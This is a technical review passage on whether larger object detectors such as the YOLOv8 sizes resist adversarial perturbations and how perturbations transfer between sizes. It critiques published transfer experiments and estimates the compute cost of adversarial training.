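# Detector size as protection against adversarial perturbations, and the compute cost of adversarial training on large vision models

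## How detectors are fooled, and how size and training cost are measured

An object detector is a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots use detectors to find people, vehicles and signs. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a model err, and is often too faint for a person to notice. Anyone choosing a detector needs to know whether a bigger one resists these perturbations and how much compute it takes to train one that does.

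The question of detector size is tied to that of adversarial training, because size seems to help only in some circumstances. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers of small images on perturbed examples and found that a network needs more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label clean images correctly. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports attacks on models without such training, using three sizes of DINOv2, a family of general-purpose vision models, from 21 million to 300 million parameters. It concludes that larger capacity alone gives no protection. Those experiments concerned classification and image retrieval, though, and a detector has more parts that can fail.

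### Boxes, scores and the detection loss

A detector's two main parts are the backbone, which turns the image into features, and the head, which turns those features into boxes and class names. Features are arrays of numbers that encode edges, textures and shapes. Ultralytics, which develops several recent models in the widely used YOLO series, counts a third part, the neck, which sits between the two and merges features from different scales. Developers usually pre-train the backbone on a large classification dataset such as ImageNet, then train the whole detector on images with labelled boxes. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) point out in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that backbones evolve largely independently of the other parts. The same head can be paired with a small backbone or a huge one, so much of what people mean by "detector size" is backbone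 size.

The head outputs far more boxes than the image has objects. Each box comes with a confidence score for each class, and some designs add an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object. The software first drops boxes with low scores. It then removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Detectors based on DETR, which uses a transformer to predict the set of boxes directly, skip non-maximum suppression.

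An attacker can target any of these parts. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks that lower scores so that objects vanish, raise scores so that phantom objects appear, and change the class or shift the box. Some attacks flood the duplicate-removal step with boxes to slow the detector down.

Most of these attacks work through the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a detector it is typically a sum of three terms, often with weights:

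$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

The classification term grows when the head gives the true class a low probability. If the head assigns "person" a probability of 0.9 for a person in the image, the usual cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.30. The localisation term measures how far the four coordinates of the predicted box are from the true ones. The objectness term penalises a high objectness score on empty background and a low one on a real object. In designs without a separate objectness score, the class confidence also indicates whether an object is present.

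When a detector is scored, a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is about 67%. Under AP50, a box needs at least 50% overlap, so this one passes. The stricter mAP (mean average precision) used on COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs, averages over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. The box passes at 50, 55, 60 and 65% and fails at the other six. If it were the only prediction for the only object, AP50 would be 100% and mAP 40%.

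Misses and false alarms also lower average precision. Suppose a set of images contains two dogs, and the detector returns three "dog" boxes, in order of confidence: one right, one wrong, one right. Precision is one out of one when the detector finds the first dog and two out of three when it finds the second, which averages to 83%. If an attack suppresses the third box, the detector misses the second dog and average precision falls to 50%, a loss of 33 points or a relative drop of 40%. The score for a whole dataset averages these figures over all classes. Papers name this score differently, and older ones often use "mAP" for the version with a 50% overlap threshold.

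### Attacks within a budget

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. Write x for the image, y for the correct boxes and labels, θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where the condition under the "max" says that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 allows a change of about 3% of the full range.

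Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient tells, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the budget. (The name speaks of descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

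If a colour value is 120 in the clean image and ε = 8, PGD can change it to anything from 112 to 128. PGD usually starts from a random point within this budget, so the value might currently be 127. With a step size of α = 2, a gradient of +0.0004 raises the value to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. A gradient of −0.0004 would lower it to 125. The step depends only on the gradient's sign, not its magnitude. In a 640 by 640 pixel image, PGD updates about 1.2 million colour values this way at every step.

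Attacks on detectors date from 2017, when Xie, Wang and colleagues cut the mAP of one version of the detector Faster R-CNN from 72.07% to 3.36% (*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*). When they randomly shuffled the perturbations before adding them, mAP fell only to 71.97%, so the damage came almost entirely from the pattern of the noise rather than its amount.

An attack's strength depends on its perturbation budget, the number and size of its steps, and the loss it maximises, so a robustness figure means little without these details. Li and colleagues compared several step sizes and found that a quarter of the budget was the most effective. Their standard test uses 20 steps at ε = 8. When the attack maximised only the classification loss, it reduced the AP50 of an ordinary Faster R-CNN from 80.4% to 0.1%, and that of SSD, an older and simpler detector, from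 76.2% to 1.3%. When it maximised only the localisation loss, SSD's AP50 fell to 5.3%.

A robustness figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients, as in the figures just given. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one model, the source, and uses it against another, the target. It works only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses. Xie and colleagues found that perturbations transferred better between networks of the same architecture than between different ones. Perturbation size also matters. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), small perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN did not transfer to YOLO, while large and obvious patterns often did. Both findings bear on any claim that perturbations made on large detectors also fool smaller ones. If the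 source and target are two sizes of one model family, they share a design and usually their training data, and the transfer may owe more to these similarities than to the size of the source.

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area of the image, where the attacker can usually set the pixels to anything. The attack is limited by the patch's area, so there is no way to convert between patch results and ε. Attackers can print patches and stick them on signs or wear them on clothes, which makes patches the more practical threat in the physical world. A patch attack is white-box if the attacker optimised the pattern on the target model, and transferred if they optimised it on a different one.

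### Three measures of size

Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, or by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it needs to process one image. They also use the depth of its backbone, which is the number of layers an image passes through one after another.

YOLOv8 shows how the three relate. Ultralytics released it in January 2023 in five sizes (n, s, m, l and x) and now recommends a later model, YOLO26, for new projects. Ultralytics' table gives parameters, operations and mAP on COCO, all for 640-pixel images. The depth and width multipliers and the layer counts come from the configuration file, which the Chinese-language guide *YOLOv8配置文件yolov8.yaml解读* reproduces.

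| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billion FLOPs) | Depth multiplier | Width multiplier | Layers, whole network | mAP on COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 3.2 | 8.7 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 225 | 37.3 |
| YOLOv8s | 11.2 | 28.6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 225 | 44.9 |
| YOLOv8m | 25.9 | 78.9 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 295 | 50.2 |
| YOLOv8l | 43.7 | 165.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 365 | 52.9 |
| YOLOv8x | 68.2 | 257.8 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 365 | 53.9 |

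The depth multiplier sets how often the network repeats its blocks of layers, and the width multiplier sets how many channels (parallel feature maps) each layer has. From n to x, the parameters grow 21-fold and the operations about 30-fold. Depth takes only three values across the five models: s has three and a half times the parameters of n at the same depth, and x is wider than l but equally deep. An experiment on these models can therefore show a trend with size without showing whether depth or width causes it.

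The number of operations also depends on image size. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so doubling an image's height and width roughly quadruples the operations without changing the number of parameters. Counting conventions also differ. Ultralytics' published code doubles the output of its profiling tool because the tool counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. A paper that doesn't double this output reports half as many operations for the same model.

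Larger models start from a higher clean mAP, shown in the last column, so their accuracy can be mistaken for resistance. If an attack removed 90% of every model's clean mAP, YOLOv8n would be left with an mAP of 3.7% and YOLOv8x with 5.4%. The larger model would look more resistant, although both had lost the same share.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed images computed against it. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

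$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack described earlier, which finds the perturbation that increases the loss most for the current weights. The outer part is ordinary training, which changes the weights to reduce the average loss on these perturbed images. The two alternate batch by batch, so the model always trains against perturbations computed on its latest weights or weights close to them. For a detector, the detection loss replaces the classification loss, and the rest stays the same.

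An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for the weights. Adversarial training with a K-step PGD attack takes a forward and a backward pass for each attack step, because the gradient changes whenever the image does, and then one more pair to update the weights. It therefore takes about K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. With ten attack steps, a model that would ordinarily train in one day takes about eleven days.

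Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give this rule in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, but their measured training times are shorter than it predicts. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, their classifier took 811 minutes to train normally, 2,053 with two attack steps and 5,157 with seven. Adversarial training therefore took 2.5 and 6.4 times as long as normal training, where the rule predicts 3 and 8. The increase was almost exactly linear, at about 621 minutes for each attack step, so one attack step took about 77% as long as a normal training step.

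The shortfall arises because an attack step needs the gradient for the image only, whereas a weight update also needs the gradients for all the weights. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025), a paper on image generation, counts a backward pass for the input alone as one forward pass and a backward pass that includes the weights as two. By that count, an attack step takes two units of compute and an ordinary training step takes three, so adversarial training with K attack steps takes 1 + 2K/3 times as much compute as ordinary training. This ratio is 2.3 for two attack steps and 5.7 for seven. The measured times fall between this ratio and K + 1. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses the lower count for attack steps on language models, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models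 training time in the same form, as a fixed time for an ordinary epoch plus additional time for each attack step. Some papers round differently. *Fast is better than free* (2020), for example, leaves out the weight update and describes adversarial training as K times slower. K + 1 is a fair rule of thumb, though a little high.

This factor applies to each batch, however. If the model also needs more epochs to converge, the total compute rises further, which is why the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the factor a minimum for the whole training run. Once trained, the model runs at the same speed as before, because adversarial training does not change its layers. Some forms of adversarial training need less compute, such as the one Shafahi and colleagues propose, which reuses the gradients of the weight update to perturb the images.

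One training pass on one image takes about 30 times as much arithmetic for YOLOv8x, the largest model, as for YOLOv8n, the smallest. Adversarial training with ten attack steps multiplies the compute by another 11, so adversarial training of YOLOv8x needs roughly 330 times as much compute per image as ordinary training of YOLOv8n.

### Three meanings of "harder to fool"

A claim that larger detectors are harder to fool may mean that the attack needs more distortion, that it needs more steps, or that the detector keeps more of its accuracy at a fixed budget. A detector can do better on one of these without doing better on the others, and only accuracy at a fixed budget is a standard measure of robustness. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, define robust performance as a model's score on attacked images and rank models by it. They list distortion and the number of queries to the model separately,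 as properties of the attack.

In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) attack several sizes of YOLOv8. Their method keeps adding noise inside the predicted boxes until no boxes remain or it reaches a preset limit. Such an attack measures how much distortion it added and how many steps it took before it stopped.

The number of steps is the weakest evidence of the three, because halving the step size roughly doubles the steps an attack needs against the same model. The method of Pham and colleagues also moves each pixel in proportion to the gradient, whereas PGD uses only the gradient's sign. With their method, a model with small gradients takes more steps to fool than one with large gradients, even if perturbations of the same size would fool both. Gradients can easily differ in scale between models of different width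 and depth, so a larger model might take more steps to fool for reasons unrelated to its resistance.

Distortion is a better measure, since it describes the perturbed image. But a more efficient attack might succeed with less distortion, so the value measured for one attack is only an upper limit on what is necessary. The stopping rule may also favour large models, because the attack continues until no boxes remain, and a detector that finds more objects in the clean image has more boxes to lose. Pham and colleagues also measure distortion by how poorly the perturbed image correlates with the original, which cannot be converted into a maximum change per pixel.

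Measuring accuracy at a fixed budget avoids these problems by giving every model the same attack and the same limit. However, a weak attack makes any model look robust, and a very strong one hides the differences between models. At ε = 8, the ordinary detectors that Li and colleagues tested had almost no accuracy left, so comparing them could not show whether size helped. Comparing undefended detectors therefore requires a smaller budget, and reporting the relative drop alongside the remaining mAP so that a better clean score is not mistaken for robustness.

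## YOLOv8 in five sizes: resistance and transfer

In December 2024, Pham and colleagues published experiments in which they attacked all five sizes of YOLOv8 directly, then tested each set of perturbed images on the other four sizes and on three detectors from outside the family. Most of their results support the claims that larger detectors are harder to fool and that perturbations made on them also fool smaller ones. But in their one worked example, the images made on large models also carried far more noise, so it is hard to know how much of the transfer comes from size.

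### Gradient ascent inside the boxes

The attack changes only the parts of the image where the detector currently finds objects. At each iteration, the detector runs on the current image and returns its boxes. The attack turns these into a mask that is zero everywhere else, computes the gradient of the detection loss for the image, and moves the pixels inside the mask in the direction that raises the loss:

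$$I'_{i} = I'_{i-1} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I'_{i-1}} \cdot M\left[f(I'_{i-1})\right]$$

Here I′ is the perturbed image, f the detector, M the mask and λ the step size. The detector runs again at each step, so an object's pixels stop changing once its box disappears, unless another box covers them.

The attack stops when no boxes remain or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations. The attacker can also set a distortion limit or target success rate at which it stops. Pham and colleagues define distortion as D = 1 − NCC, where NCC is the normalised cross-correlation of the original and perturbed images. NCC is 1 for identical images and falls as the noise grows.

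This measure does not rise in proportion to the noise. Let r be the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the image. If the noise is unrelated to what the image shows, then

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} \approx \frac{r^2}{2}$$

for small r. Doubling the noise therefore roughly quadruples the distortion, and a ratio between two distortion figures overstates the difference in noise.

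### How much noise each size needs

With the same distortion limit for every model, YOLOv8n was the easiest to fool and YOLOv8x the hardest. At a distortion of 10%, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and raising the limit further increased the success rate only slightly. The number of iterations rose roughly in proportion to model size.

Pham and colleagues give similarity figures for all five sizes on a single photograph of a bear. The last column below is an estimate of r from the formula above.

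| Model | Similarity (NCC) | Distortion | Noise relative to image contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| YOLOv8s | 0.9962 | 0.0038 | 9% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.9925 | 0.0075 | 12% |
| YOLOv8l | 0.9580 | 0.0420 | 30% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.9436 | 0.0564 | 35% |

The distortion is 141 times as high for YOLOv8x as for YOLOv8n, which corresponds to about 12 times as much noise. The noise triples between n and s, which have the same depth, but rises by only about a sixth between l and x, which also share a depth. These figures come from one photograph, so the pattern may not hold for others.

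These are large perturbations. In an image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 60, the noise would average about 2 levels for YOLOv8n, 21 for YOLOv8x, and 29 at the 10% limit, where the success rate levels off. A PGD perturbation with ε = 8 averages at most 8 levels, a distortion of about 0.9%. PGD at that strength reduces the accuracy of ordinary detectors such as Faster R-CNN to nearly zero, so a more efficient attack might well fool YOLOv8x with much less noise than this attack used.

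The confidence threshold may also explain part of the difference between sizes. In these comparisons the detector discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.75, so the attack only had to push each box under that value. If a small model gives a person a confidence of 0.80 and a large one 0.92, the attack has to lower the first by 0.05 and the second by 0.17. YOLOv8n seems to produce less confident boxes. At a threshold of 0.50, Pham and colleagues measured a clean mAP of 25.04% for YOLOv8n and 40.02% for YOLOv8x, while Ultralytics lists 37.3% and 53.9%. If the threshold explains the whole gap between the two sets of figures, it reduces mAP by 33% for YOLOv8n and by about 26% for each of the other four sizes.

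Results also vary widely from image to image. At a threshold of 0.50, an image with separate objects took 90 iterations, and one where an orange's box lay inside a person's took about 580. Pham and colleagues ran the size comparisons on a subset of images, so a different subset might have given a noticeably different slope.

Adversarial images made on the model itself reduced mAP on COCO to almost zero for all five sizes: 0.06% for YOLOv8n, 0.03% for s, 0.02% for m and l, and 0.05% for x. The attack had to add more noise and run longer on larger models, but size gave no protection against an attacker willing to do both. Pham and colleagues write that larger models "might easily overcome adversarial attacks", which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

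### Transfer between sizes on COCO

For the transfer tests, Pham and colleagues used one detector to perturb the COCO validation images, then ran the other detectors on the perturbed images at a confidence threshold of 0.50. The table gives each YOLOv8 model's remaining mAP, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Images made on | n | s | m | l | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 25.04 | 33.26 | 36.98 | 38.94 | 40.02 |
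| YOLOv8n | 0.06 (100%) | 18.12 (46%) | 25.19 (32%) | 28.25 (27%) | 29.52 (26%) |
| YOLOv8s | 3.32 (87%) | 0.03 (100%) | 16.71 (55%) | 20.68 (47%) | 22.45 (44%) |
| YOLOv8m | 2.21 (91%) | 4.35 (87%) | 0.02 (100%) | 13.12 (66%) | 15.32 (62%) |
| YOLOv8l | 1.69 (93%) | 3.52 (89%) | 6.90 (81%) | 0.02 (100%) | 11.37 (72%) |
| YOLOv8x | 1.42 (94%) | 2.93 (91%) | 5.47 (85%) | 6.50 (83%) | 0.05 (100%) |
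| Faster R-CNN | 3.86 (85%) | 6.96 (79%) | 10.51 (72%) | 13.09 (66%) | 13.96 (65%) |

Adversarial images made on YOLOv8x removed 94% of YOLOv8n's mAP, while those made on YOLOv8n removed only 26% of YOLOv8x's. This gap is weaker support for the transfer claim than it looks, because it reflects both the strength of the images and the weakness of the target. We can partly separate the two using the table.

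Within a row, every model is tested on the same images, so the distortion is the same for all of them. The Faster R-CNN row is the most useful because Faster R-CNN is not related to any YOLOv8 model. Images made on Faster R-CNN removed 85% of YOLOv8n's mAP and 65% of YOLOv8x's, with the other sizes in order between them. Images made on the other two outside detectors gave the same ordering. The loss fell from 88% for YOLOv8n to 64% for YOLOv8x with Swin-T, which uses a small transformer backbone, and from 76% to 55% with RetinaNet, an older convolutional detector. These results are the study's best evidence that larger models are more resistant, because the noise is equal across sizes and the source detectors don't resemble the small models more than the large ones.

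Even here, the comparison depends on whether the loss is measured in points of mAP or as a share of the starting score. Adversarial images made using Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv8s's mAP by 26.3 points and YOLOv8x's by 26.1, with m and l losing about the same. The larger models kept a greater share because they started higher. YOLOv8n lost the fewest points, 21.2, but its starting mAP was only 25.

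Each column shows one target detector attacked with images made on different source models. Faster R-CNN lost 51% of its mAP to images made on YOLOv8n, 65% to those made on YOLOv8s, 75% on YOLOv8m, 77% on YOLOv8l and 81% on YOLOv8x. The losses for RetinaNet and Swin-T also rise steadily with the size of the source model. Pham and colleagues attribute this trend to the architectural complexity of larger models, which they think produces perturbations of features that many backbones share, but they did not test this explanation.

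The same results show that transfer depends a lot on architecture. Adversarial images made on Faster R-CNN removed 97% of RetinaNet's mAP, more than any transfer between two sizes of YOLOv8. Pham and colleagues list both detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, and Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks generally transfer better between detectors that share a backbone architecture. Images made on Faster R-CNN also hurt YOLOv8x more than those made on YOLOv8n, s or m, even though Faster R-CNN's clean mAP of 27.90% is well below that of s or m.

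### Stronger images from larger models

The direct attacks reduced every source model's performance to near zero. On the bear photograph, this took about 12 times as much noise for YOLOv8x as for YOLOv8n. Pham and colleagues give no distortion figures for the images in the transfer tests. If those images followed the same pattern, the ones made on YOLOv8x were far noisier than the ones made on YOLOv8n, and the comparisons down each column are between attacks with different amounts of noise.

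A formula from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, shows why this matters. They treat the target's loss as roughly linear near the clean image and limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the perturbation to ε. The best perturbation for the source then points along the source's gradient, and it raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \cdot \|\nabla \ell_{\text{target}}\| \cdot \cos\theta$$

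where θ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. The target's gradient measures how sensitive it is to any change in the image. The cosine measures how far the two models agree about which changes do harm.

The angle between the two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the source. At an equal budget, any difference between attacking n with images from x and attacking x with images from n must therefore come from the target's sensitivity. If the two models were equally sensitive, the damage would be equal in both directions. With 12 times as much noise, the images from x would do 12 times as much damage as those from n, although neither model is a better source. Noise of this size is too large for the linear approximation to be accurate, but the approximation shows that an asymmetry can arise even if the source's size has no effect.

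The stopping rule puts the small models at a further disadvantage. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks using the full budget to push an image as far as possible into the wrong class tend to transfer better than attacks that stop at the smallest successful change. The attack on YOLOv8n stops once the boxes are gone, when the image is distorted just enough to fool that model. If it had continued to the distortion that YOLOv8x needed, the images might have transferred much better.

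Some of the damage may not be adversarial. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025), in *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*, added plain Gaussian noise to COCO images and found that YOLOv8n lost 9.9 points of mAP (27%) and YOLOv8x lost 6.6 points (12%), so noise hurts small models more even when it isn't adversarial. Xie and colleagues shuffled their perturbations to rule out this effect, and the same check would be more important here because the noise is much stronger.

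A fair test could use each model size to perturb images up to the method's distortion limit, without stopping when the boxes disappear, and then compare how well the perturbed images transfer. Patch attacks also allow a fair comparison when every detector faces a patch of the same area.

Large models might still be better sources at an equal budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that perturbations transfer better from robust models to non-robust ones than the other way round. Its explanation is that robust models are sensitive in a few compact image regions that also matter to other models, while non-robust models are sensitive in broad, noisy regions that a robust target can ignore. Perturbations may likewise transfer better from YOLOv8x to YOLOv8n than in the other direction. This is only a hypothesis, because the robust models in that work have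 defences and none of the YOLOv8 models does.

### Nearly equal transfer on PASCAL VOC

Pham and colleagues repeated the transfer tests with the same models on PASCAL VOC, an older set of everyday photographs, and the asymmetry almost vanished. Images made on YOLOv8n lowered YOLOv8x's score from 64.00% to 1.25%, a relative drop of 98%, and images made on YOLOv8x lowered YOLOv8n's score from 45.15% to 0.31%, a relative drop of 99%.

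They take this as a sign that the attack generalises. Oddly, though, images made on YOLOv8n removed 51% of Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO and 99% on VOC. Images made on Faster R-CNN were about as effective against YOLOv8 on both datasets, removing 85% of YOLOv8n's mAP and 65% of YOLOv8x's on COCO, and 89% and 69% on VOC. So the VOC photographs are not simply easier to attack. Perhaps the perturbations made on YOLOv8 were much stronger on VOC, but the results include no distortion figures to confirm this.

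On VOC, every set of adversarial images made on a YOLOv8 model cut every target's mAP by at least 98%, which leaves too little room to compare sources. The results show that a small detector can be a very effective source under some conditions, but not whether a large one is better at an equal budget.

The success rates that Pham and colleagues quote in their text need care, because several do not match their own tables:

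- They describe YOLOv8s as the model that images from YOLOv8x attacked best on COCO, at 91.19%, although YOLOv8n lost 94%.
- For Swin-T on VOC they repeat the COCO figure of 73.61%. The fall from 53.35% to 0.67% is a drop of 98.7%.
- Their average of 86.6% for YOLOv8x on COCO is only reproducible if it includes the attack of YOLOv8x on itself. Without that, the average is 84.7%.
- The abstract gives 98% as the highest success rate for black-box attacks, whereas their VOC results reach 99.31%.

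These slips do not change the pattern across sizes, and the drops given above come from the mAP values themselves.

Pham and colleagues also remark that if larger models resist attacks, the computing power needed for adversarial training and deployment becomes a concern. They did no adversarial training, however, and report no training times, operation counts or running speeds.

### Classifiers at equal budgets

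Image classifiers are easier to compare at a fixed budget, and here there is support for the resistance claim. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) attacked ResNets (convolutional networks) with 23 to 965 million parameters and Vision Transformers with 86 and 307 million. Each attack used the model's own gradients and took eight PGD steps of an eighth of a grey level each, within a budget of one grey level.

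Larger models tended to keep more of their accuracy under attack. Pre-training on more images also helped, so anyone comparing models of different sizes needs to check that they had the same training data. Among the models with the most pre-training data, the benefit of size under PGD levelled off above about 300 million parameters. YOLOv8x has 68 million, so Pham and colleagues saw gains in models well below that size.

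The perturbations hardly transferred between the two architectures. Those made on Vision Transformers lowered ResNet accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and those made on ResNets lowered Vision Transformer accuracy by at most 0.6. Perturbations made on a 307-million-parameter transformer lowered the largest ResNet's accuracy by only 0.7 points. Perturbations of a single grey level are bound to transfer weakly, but the large size of the source models did not make up for the difference in architecture.

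The evidence from classifiers on the transfer claim is mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made perturbations on several networks, all with ε = 15 and five steps, and tested them on ImageNet photographs that every network labelled correctly. Images made on ResNet-101 fooled the shallower ResNet-18 in 57.2% of cases, and images made on ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-101 in 43.4%. So the asymmetry that Pham and colleagues found on COCO can exist at an equal budget, though in a much milder form.

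But ResNet-101 was not the better source in general. Wu and colleagues also tested both sets of images on four networks of other designs:

| Target | Fooled by images from ResNet-18 | Fooled by images from ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 58.0% | 41.6% |
| VGG-16 | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.2% | 46.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 35.8% | 43.2% |

ResNet-18 was the better source for three of the four targets. It was also easier to fool than ResNet-101. Images made on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-18 63.8% of the time and ResNet-101 50.7% of the time. ResNet-101 therefore probably did better in the direct comparison because ResNet-18 is the easier target, as the formula of Demontis and colleagues would predict.

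The asymmetry ran the other way in a test on handwritten digits. Adversarial images made on a network with two hidden layers fooled one with eight layers 49.4% of the time, while the reverse attack succeeded 29.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues advise against using deep models as sources for transfer attacks, but they acknowledge some exceptions among their ResNets and say they do not fully understand the effect.

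Demontis and colleagues also recommend simpler source models, but their result is little evidence about size. Their two neural networks for telling eights from nines were the same size, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The one they call less complex had stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes the learned function smoother. At an equal perturbation budget, the smoother models were better sources on average. They also had smaller gradients and needed larger perturbations before they failed.

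YOLOv8x showed a similar combination, since it resisted longer and, on COCO, produced images that transferred better. If the larger YOLOv8 models have smoother loss surfaces, smoothness could explain both findings, and parameter count would matter only insofar as it correlates with smoothness. Measuring the gradients of the five models would test this. The relation between capacity and transfer may differ after adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations transferred less well between two wide networks trained with PGD than between two narrower ones.

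### The YOLO families at a fixed budget

Apostolidis and Papakostas later compared YOLO sizes under identical attack settings. They tested every available size of each family from YOLOv3 to YOLO11 on 5,000 COCO images. Their two attacks were ten-step PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget. The budgets ran from 0.01 to 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 2.5 to 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. They first resized all images to 640 by 640 pixels and used the mAP on the resized images as the clean score.

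At the largest budget, the YOLOv8 models lost the following:

| Model | Clean mAP after resizing (%) | Points lost to FGSM | Relative drop | Points lost to PGD | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 33.8 | 11.3 | 33% | 7.8 | 23% |
| YOLOv8s | 41.4 | 10.8 | 26% | 7.2 | 17% |
| YOLOv8m | 46.9 | 8.8 | 19% | 6.0 | 13% |
| YOLOv8l | 49.7 | 7.8 | 16% | 5.2 | 10% |
| YOLOv8x | 50.7 | 7.2 | 14% | 4.9 | 10% |

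Larger models lost fewer mAP points and a smaller share of their mAP. In every family with several sizes, the largest model also lost a smaller share than the smallest. Under FGSM at this budget, the smallest models lost 20% to 36% of their mAP, and the largest lost 12% to 17%. The ordering therefore does not depend on Pham and colleagues' attack, its stopping rule or its measure of distortion.

The attacks were weak, however. At a budget of 0.03, which is close to ε = 8, PGD lowered no YOLOv8 model's score by more than one point, whereas direct PGD attacks at that budget reduce ordinary detectors' scores to almost zero. Apostolidis and Papakostas describe their attacks as black-box but do not name a source model in their attack settings, so it is unclear how closely the source resembled each target. They also set the PGD step to 0.1, which is at least as large as every budget they tested.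 With smaller budgets, most steps move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other, so the attack cannot refine the perturbation. That may be why PGD did less damage than single-step FGSM at budgets of 0.03 and above, although it should do more.

The losses to FGSM at the largest budget are close to those from plain Gaussian noise, under which YOLOv8n lost 27% of its mAP and YOLOv8x lost 12%. The experiment may therefore measure tolerance of noise at least as much as resistance to an attack. The larger model was not more tolerant of every kind of damage. When Apostolidis and Papakostas pixelated the images, YOLOv8x lost 17% of its mAP and YOLOv8n lost 14%.

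Size is a poor guide to resistance across model families. Under FGSM at the largest perturbation budget, YOLOv10x (29.5 million parameters) lost 15% of its mAP, YOLOv5x (97.3 million) lost 17%, and a newer implementation of YOLOv3 (103.8 million) lost 19%.

Apostolidis and Papakostas rate another family, YOLOX, as the most robust and suggest that how it matches predicted boxes to true ones during training may be the reason. Most of its apparent advantage comes from a low starting score, because they rank the models by points lost and resizing had already cut the clean mAP of the largest YOLOX from 51.1% to 35.4%. As a share of that lower score, its loss to FGSM at the largest budget was 12.1%, compared with 12.6% for the largest YOLO11. Under PGD, the losses were 7.9% for YOLOX and 7.8% for YOLO11.

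A detector's resistance to transferred or weak attacks does not predict its resistance to an attacker who has its weights. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between white-box and black-box robustness among the detectors they tested. One version of YOLOv3 had the largest mAP drop under white-box attack (43.38%) and the smallest under black-box attack (4.41%). To learn whether size helps against a direct attack, researchers would have to attack each of the five YOLOv8 models through its own gradients, with the same loss, number of steps and small perturbation budget. *Fluently Lying* (2026) uses this design to compare detectors that differ in how they compute, with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 and a step size of a quarter of the budget. The same protocol would also work for detectors that differ only in size.

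## Adversarial patches tested across 28 detectors

Patch attacks avoid the unequal budgets of the YOLOv8 transfer tests if every patch has the same area. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, made ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 on every detector. Patches made on larger models usually transferred better, but the differences between model families were at least as striking.

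The 28 detectors came from YOLO versions 7 to 10, YOLO-NAS (a variant whose architecture came from an automated search), and RT-DETR (a transformer-based real-time detector). All used the official weights, trained on COCO.

### Making and placing the patches

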